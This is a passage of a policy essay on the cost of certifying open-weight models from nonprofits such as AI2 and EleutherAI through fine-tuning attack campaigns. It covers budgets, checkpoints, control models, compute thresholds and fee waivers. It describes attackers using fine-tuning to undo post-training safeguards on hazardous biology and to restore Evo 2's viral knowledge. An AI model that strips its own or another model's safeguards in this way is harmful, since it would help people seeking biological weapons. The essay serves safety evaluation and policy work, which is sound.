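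These groups publish much more than weights. In November 2025, AI2's *Olmo 3* presented a model family along with its whole training process, so that users could trace the models back to their data. AI2 also published the base models, which it had not trained to refuse anything. Anyone who wants an Olmo 3 model without refusals can download one, so certifying that its refusals survive fine-tuning would be pointless. The useful claim to certify for a release like this is the threshold claim, that the model stays below a stated level of danger whatever an attacker does to it.

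### What they can afford

AI2 spent $145.4 million in 2024, more than three times its 2021 spending, according to tax filings in ProPublica's *The Allen Institute For Artificial Intelligence*. Contributions made up 99% of its income. Holdings' *Eleutherai Institute*, a profile on an accounting company's website, lists EleutherAI's revenue as $2.8 million and its assets as $845,000 but gives no year. METR, a nonprofit that might test EleutherAI's models, took in $13.6 million in 2024, nearly five times EleutherAI's listed revenue, according to ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*.

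Here is what one campaign of each type would take from the two budgets:

| Campaign | Share of AI2's 2024 spending | Share of EleutherAI's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Automated screen ($9,000 to $34,000) | Under 0.1% | 0.3% to 1.2% |
| Standard campaign ($160,000 to $640,000) | 0.1% to 0.4% | 6% to 23% |
| Worst-case campaign ($1.3 million to $6.4 million) | 0.9% to 4.4% | 46% to 229% |

The table makes AI2 look freer to pay than it is, because much of its money is reserved for specific purposes. *Ai2 gets $5M from Google* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Google is giving it about $5 million, plus $1.8 million in cloud credits, to turn a weather model into a tool for projecting climate change. Olmo's leader also ran a $152 million project with Nvidia and the US National Science Foundation until Microsoft hired her, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft hires top AI researchers from Allen Institute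 for AI*. AI2 couldn't spend either sum on attacking its own models unless the funder agreed.

GeekWire reports that AI2's main philanthropic backer has moved towards applied uses of AI and now funds AI2 through proposals, a change that contributed to several senior departures. Under that system, AI2 would have to request money for the certifier's fee months before it knew how capable the model was.

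EleutherAI has the same problem on a smaller scale. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, recommended giving it $2,642,273 over four years for research on what goes on inside AI models, not for certification. That is about $660,000 a year, barely more than the highest price of one standard campaign.

### Why a small model is hardly cheaper to certify

A certifier's price has a part that grows with the model and a part that doesn't:

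price = A + b × N,

where A covers staff, test-takers and outside review, N is the number of active parameters and b is the computing cost for each one. For the standard campaign on a model with 32 billion active parameters, A is about $353,000 and b × N about $17,000. For a model with 2.7 billion, b × N falls to about $1,400 and A stays put. The model is 12 times smaller, and the certificate costs 4% less.

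Training costs shrink much faster. In November 2026 AI2 released Olmicro, five models with between 275 million and 2.7 billion weights. *Introducing Olmicro* puts the main training run for the smallest at about a day on eight B300 chips, and training for the largest at about a week on 128 of them. The costs below use November's implied B300 price for Olmicro and October's H100 prices for the rest. The figures for Olmo 3 and Apertus estimate training compute as 6 × weights × training tokens, with about 5.5 trillion tokens for Olmo 3, about 15 trillion for Apertus, and 30% utilisation for both.

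| Model | Computing cost of training | A $370,000 campaign compared with that |
|---|---|---|
| Olmicro, 275 million weights | $2,100 | About 180 times as much |
| Deep Ignorance, 6.9 billion | $43,000 to $55,000 | 7 to 9 times as much |
| Olmicro, 2.7 billion | $233,000 | 1.6 times as much |
| Olmo 3, 32 billion | $2.7 million to $3.5 million | 11% to 14% |
| Apertus, 70 billion | $16 million to $21 million | About 2% |

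A flat fee would therefore add modestly to the cost of Apertus, but it would probably end models like the small Olmicro ones, which are also the least likely to help anyone do serious harm. Researchers had asked AI2 for models they could study on modest hardware, and a student who trains one for $2,000 won't be able to raise another $370,000 to certify it.

Delays would also hurt noncommercial releasers. Olmicro was the first of four AI2 releases in one week, part of a series that AI2 describes as covering model training, research agents and AI that handles images as well as text. Running a separate standard campaign for each release would have cost about $1.5 million. Certifiers would have had to run four campaigns of 8 to 12 weeks at the same time, or AI2 would have had to spread the releases over most of a year.

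### One certificate or 1,707?

AI2 released five sets of weights with Olmicro, along with 1,707 intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at regular points during training. Researchers use them to see when a model picks up a skill, or to restart training from an earlier point. EleutherAI did the same with Pythia, whose original 16 models came with 154 checkpoints each, or 2,464 in all.

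A certificate normally covers one exact set of weights. At $370,000 each, certificates for all of Olmicro's checkpoints would cost about $630 million, more than four times what AI2 spent in 2024. Even automated screens at the usual price would cost $15 million to $58 million.

Most of that money would pay people to repeat work they had already done. Once an engineer has the attacks running on one Olmicro checkpoint, the same software should work on the others. An automated screen of a 32-billion-parameter model takes 500 to 1,000 GPU hours, so screening a 2.7-billion-parameter model should take 42 to 84 and cost $116 to $298. At that price, screening all 1,707 checkpoints would cost $200,000 to $510,000 in computing. The actual total would be lower because many of the checkpoints belong to the smaller models.

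It would cost even less to test the finished 2.7-billion-parameter model properly and then screen only a random sample of the other checkpoints for any that are worse. If 5% of the checkpoints were more dangerous than the finished model, a sample of 59 would miss them all about 4.8% of the time (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048). The computing would cost $7,000 to $18,000, and an engineer might need a week to run the tests.

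Even with that result, as many as 85 checkpoints could still be worse. Neighbouring checkpoints are very similar, so any bad ones would probably come in runs, and sampling at even intervals should find a run more reliably than sampling at random.

Testing a sample of earlier checkpoints as well as the final one is worth the cost. The final checkpoint may usually be the most dangerous because it has learned the most, but more training can also make a model harder to adapt. In 2025, Jacob Springer and colleagues reported that a one-billion-parameter Olmo model trained on 3 trillion tokens did worse after ordinary fine-tuning than its 2.3-trillion-token checkpoint did after the same fine-tuning. An attacker might likewise get more out of an earlier checkpoint than the final one.

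Testing across model sizes may be easier to reduce. Ai2 fitted a trend line to the benchmark scores of the four smaller Olmicro models, and the line predicted the largest model's score to within 0.3 points. Nobody has shown that scores on hazardous biology after an attack rise just as smoothly with size, but if they do, evaluators could attack the largest model and spot-check the rest.

### Models that are unsafe on purpose

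To measure the effect of filtering in Deep Ignorance, EleutherAI and its partners trained an unfiltered model with the same size and settings as the filtered ones, so that any difference in biology scores had to come from the data. Rosati and colleagues also needed both versions to challenge the claim that filtering makes a model resistant.

A certifier that required a working safeguard would automatically fail the control model, which lacks the safeguard. The releasers would then have to keep the control model private, and nobody outside could check whether the safeguard worked.

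The threshold claim avoids this, and it may even make the control the best model to test first, because the control was trained on everything that the filters removed from the other models' data. If evaluators attack the control as hard as they can and it still falls well short of the danger threshold, the filtered models should too. A single campaign on the control, plus a short check on each filtered model, could cover the whole set.

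This works for a model with 6.9 billion weights, but a future control might be strong enough to cross the threshold. The releaser could then publish the filtered versions and give the control only to vetted researchers. Tse and colleagues list such restricted access among the options for models whose risks are tolerable only with extra precautions. Vetting researchers would be substantial work for an institute with 15 staff.

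### Safeguard research on borrowed computers

EleutherAI would pay for certificates from the same small budget that funds its research on safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues developed their filters on processors donated by the cloud company CoreWeave and ran their fine-tuning attacks on Isambard, a British public computing cluster. They write that the cost and effort of training language models from scratch have long kept academic and nonprofit researchers out of this work. Companies have the computing power, but they have commercial and legal reasons to disclose little about their training data.

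Early in 2026, EleutherAI and Geodesic Research wanted to study how filtering works as models get bigger, but a shortage of computing power delayed them. The answer would help certifiers, who don't know how far results from small models carry over to large ones. The money for one standard campaign would pay to train seven to nine more models the size of those in Deep Ignorance, so a certification fee could easily reduce the supply of safeguards worth certifying.

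Free help from friendly institutions might not solve the problem, because they may not be independent of the releaser. The UK's AI Security Institute worked with EleutherAI on Deep Ignorance, so it could hardly judge those models neutrally. EleutherAI also runs a programme with FAR.AI on safer training of open-weight models, and FAR.AI is the nonprofit that supplies the attackers for the EU's tests of biological and chemical risks. So few people work on tamper resistance that the most likely tester for a small releaser is often someone it already works with. A scheme that assigned testers would have to allow for this, perhaps by pairing a specialist who knows the releaser with a lead evaluator who doesn't.

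### What the two institutes have asked regulators for

EleutherAI took a position on testing duties in July 2023, while the EU was negotiating its AI Act, by signing a joint paper with Hugging Face, GitHub, Creative Commons, LAION and Open Future. The six organisations asked legislators to clarify that posting open-source components in a public repository does not by itself trigger the Act's duties, and to make requirements for general-purpose models proportionate to how people develop and use them.

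AI2 has focused more on funding. Its March 2025 recommendations for the White House's AI Action Plan mostly concerned public investment in open models and the resources for building them.

Neither institute is known to have said who should pay for fine-tuning attacks or what it would accept as a fair test. Both could still help shape the first standard, and the people who write it will probably decide whether it includes checkpoints and controls.

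### Exempting models by how much computing they used

The simplest way to help noncommercial releasers is to exempt small models from certification. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the heaviest duties apply only to models in that category. By the usual formula, Olmo 3's largest version took about 10²⁴ operations and Apertus about 6.3 × 10²⁴, so both are exempt from those duties unless the European Commission decides otherwise.

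Training compute is easy to measure, but it is a poor guide to danger. OpenAI used 2.1 million H100 hours to train gpt-oss, which comes to about 3 × 10²⁴ operations at a realistic 40% utilisation, or 7.5 × 10²⁴ at the chips' top speed. Although gpt-oss has been through the best-documented attack campaign so far, it would probably have fallen below the EU threshold, at least if only that training run counts. It also probably took about half as much compute as Apertus, though it is much better at reasoning and coding.

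The capability that developers can get from a given amount of compute also keeps rising. Olmicro's largest model roughly matches SmolLM3, a slightly bigger model from Hugging Face, after training on less than half as many tokens. A compute limit that was about right in 2024 would let through much more capable models today.

### Lighter tests for weaker models

A threshold based on ability fits the problem better. Tse and colleagues argue that open-weight releases that beat the best closed models should get the most intensive testing, including an outside audit, while those that match them should go through standard tests. Releases well below that level would need only a simplified evaluation, with the rest left to self-governance by the community and industry. Brundage and colleagues similarly aim audits at models no more than a year behind the state of the art.

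Nearly everything AI2, EleutherAI and the Swiss universities have built themselves falls in the bottom group. A simplified evaluation for that group could consist of the automated screen. EleutherAI could afford that for most of its releases, and AI agents might lower the price to between $5,000 and $18,000.

A standard set relative to the frontier can stop covering models that are still dangerous, because the frontier keeps moving. In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as having High capability in biology. A nonprofit that released an equally capable model in December 2026 would be more than a year behind the frontier, so its model would fall outside the definition that Brundage and colleagues use. The model could still give a novice real help in creating a biological threat.

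A noncommercial releaser's new model may add little risk if people can already download a better one, but somebody has to check that. Evaluators could do so fairly cheaply, for $18,000 to $68,000 in total, by running the same automated screen on the new model and on the strongest comparable model that is already public. If the new model turned out no more dangerous after the attacks, a full campaign would add little.

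The most sensible rule is probably to screen every release against an absolute danger threshold. Evaluators could then decide which models to test first by comparing them with the frontier.

### What the EU Code of Practice asks for

The EU already has a version of this for large models. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers who sign its safety chapter, which covers models with systemic risk, promise to have qualified independent evaluators test those models in addition to running their own tests.

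The Code lets a developer do without outside evaluators in two cases. The first is when its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model whose risks are acceptable. The second is when it looked for qualified evaluators early, for example with a public call lasting 20 working days, and could not appoint any. In the second case, it must account for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

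The first exception would suit noncommercial releasers well if the duty ever applied to them. The reference can be another developer's model if the signatory knows enough about it, which is easier with access to the weights. The new model must score no higher than the reference on lightweight benchmarks and have no other known difference that would make it riskier.

For open weights, that comparison should come after fine-tuning, because two models with similar benchmark scores at release may score very differently once an attacker has trained them. In Deep Ignorance, a little fine-tuning was enough to return a model whose defence was added after training to the unfiltered model's level on hazardous biology. Models trained on filtered data stayed below that level. Running a short fine-tuning attack on both models before comparing them would add some cost but make the exception much harder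 to misuse.

The second exception is less satisfactory. A small developer could probably find qualified evaluators but might not be able to pay any of them, and it is unclear whether that counts as failing to appoint one. The Code lets small and medium-sized companies ask the EU's AI Office for help and comply in simpler ways. But it doesn't set up a fund, and the developer still chooses the evaluator.

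### Free software and donated chips

Free software already covers much of the automated screen. TamperBench and the Safety Gap Toolkit are both public, and a graduate student with access to a university cluster could run either.

Donated computing helps little with a standard campaign, because computing makes up only about 5% of the price. Google's $1.8 million in cloud credits would cover the computing for over 100 standard campaigns, if Google allowed that use, but could not pay for biologists' time. Credits matter more in a worst-case campaign, where computing can account for nearly two-fifths of the price.

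The more useful gift would be the material that experts produce. A public institute could lend certifiers its private biology questions, human experts' scores on them, and the data for the attacks. At mid-range prices, this could save up to nine person-weeks of biologists' time, six person-weeks of dataset builders' time and $30,000 in payments to test-takers. Together these come to about $140,000, or nearly two-fifths of the cost of a standard campaign. The institute would have to replace the questions from time to time, since every loan raises the chance of a leak, but it could spread that cost over many models.

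### How other regulators treat those who can't pay

The FDA waives the application fee for a company's first product if the company and its affiliates have fewer than 500 employees. AI2, which had roughly 200 staff in early 2026 according to GeekWire, and EleutherAI would both be small enough. But a waiver for the first application would not help them much, because both release models every year. The FDA sets its fees by dividing the income it needs by the number of applicants it expects to pay, so larger companies cover the fees waived for small ones.

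The FDA charges small companies less for each medical device review. In the 2025 fiscal year, the standard fee for its most demanding review was about $541,000, while a small business paid about $135,000. The same three-quarters discount on a standard fine-tuning campaign would cut EleutherAI's bill to about $93,000, or 3% of its revenue, which it might be able to afford once a year.

The closest precedent is in nuclear power, where the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) exempts nonprofit educational institutions from most of its fees, including those for small research reactors. The universities still need a licence and are still inspected, but taxpayers now cover the exempted fees. The NRC originally justified the exemption by saying that universities could not pass the cost on to customers. In 1993 a federal appeals court questioned the exemption because some companies couldn't do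 so either. The court suggested a better reason, that education benefits many people who never pay for it. The NRC withdrew the exemption, then restored it the following year on roughly those grounds.

The same reasoning supports a waiver for open research models, which other people use freely. But copying the NRC's exemption would help the Swiss universities and miss AI2 and EleutherAI, because it is for institutions whose main purpose is teaching. The NRC's exemption also excludes work that a university does for paying customers. An AI waiver needs a similar limit, or a company could set up a nonprofit to release its models while it sold the hosted version itself. Counting affiliates when deciding who qualifies, as the FDA does, would prevent most of this.

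The EU's AI Act requires lower fees for small and medium-sized companies when their high-risk AI systems are officially assessed, in proportion to their size and market. This does not apply to fine-tuning tests, and the definition of a small or medium-sized company fits nonprofits poorly. It requires fewer than 250 staff and either turnover of at most €50 million or assets of at most €43 million. AI2 has few enough staff but too many assets, so whether it qualifies might depend on whether donations count as turnover. ETH Zurich, a public university with thousands of employees, would not qualify.

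Waivers need not cost much. Suppose six of the year's roughly 28 open-weight families came from noncommercial releasers (a guess), and one of the six was strong enough to need standard campaigns in both biology and hacking. Screening all six would cost about $130,000 and the two campaigns $740,000. The total of $870,000 is about 11% of an $8 million industry levy.

### Danger does not depend on tax status

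A good objection to this leniency is that a pathogen made with the help of a nonprofit's model would be just as deadly, and nobody can recall the weights, however good the releaser's intentions. California's 2025 frontier AI law shows how an exemption can go wrong, because it reserves its strictest duties for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. A nonprofit with less revenue would escape those duties however capable its model was.

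Noncommercial models can also specialise in dangerous subjects. In 2025 the Arc Institute, a nonprofit in California, and its partners released Evo 2, an open model that analyses and generates DNA sequences. As a precaution, they excluded the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from its training data. Other researchers have since restored some of the missing ability by fine-tuning a version of Evo 2 on human viruses. A test of general ability would rank Evo 2 far below any chatbot, so a rule based on that ranking would exempt it.

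Nonprofits also build on strong models made by others. In January 2025, AI2 released Tülu 3 405B, a further-trained version of Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model. Meta used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train the original, well above the EU threshold and roughly 36 times what Olmo 3 took.

EU rules would seldom apply to such a release. According to Tse and colleagues, someone who modifies a model becomes its provider once the changes significantly alter its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's guidelines set a rough threshold of one-third of the computing used to train the original model. For Llama 3.1, that would be about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations, twice what it took to train Apertus from scratch. A full fine-tuning attack on 300 million tokens would use less than a ten-thousandth of the threshold. The threshold may be a fair way to decide who has to keep records, but it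 is almost unrelated to how dangerous fine-tuning can make a model.

A better test for these releases is what the modification adds to the original model. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers retest the affected parts whenever they materially change the data, the training methods or the tools a model can use. If the original has a certificate, evaluators could repeat the ten best attacks on the new version for $22,000 to $69,000. If it doesn't, they could screen both versions and compare the results. Most academic fine-tuning, say for a new language or school maths, would probably add nothing to worry about.

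A few projects would need much more testing. A university team that trained a large open model on virology papers to speed up vaccine research might produce the dangerous capabilities that a worst-case campaign is designed to find, but it could barely afford a screen. Waiving the test because the team is poor would be a mistake, so the grant that pays for the training should also pay for the test. In a project the size of the one Nvidia and the National Science Foundation support at AI2, a mid-priced worst-case campaign would take about 2.5% of the funding, and a standard one about 0.25%.
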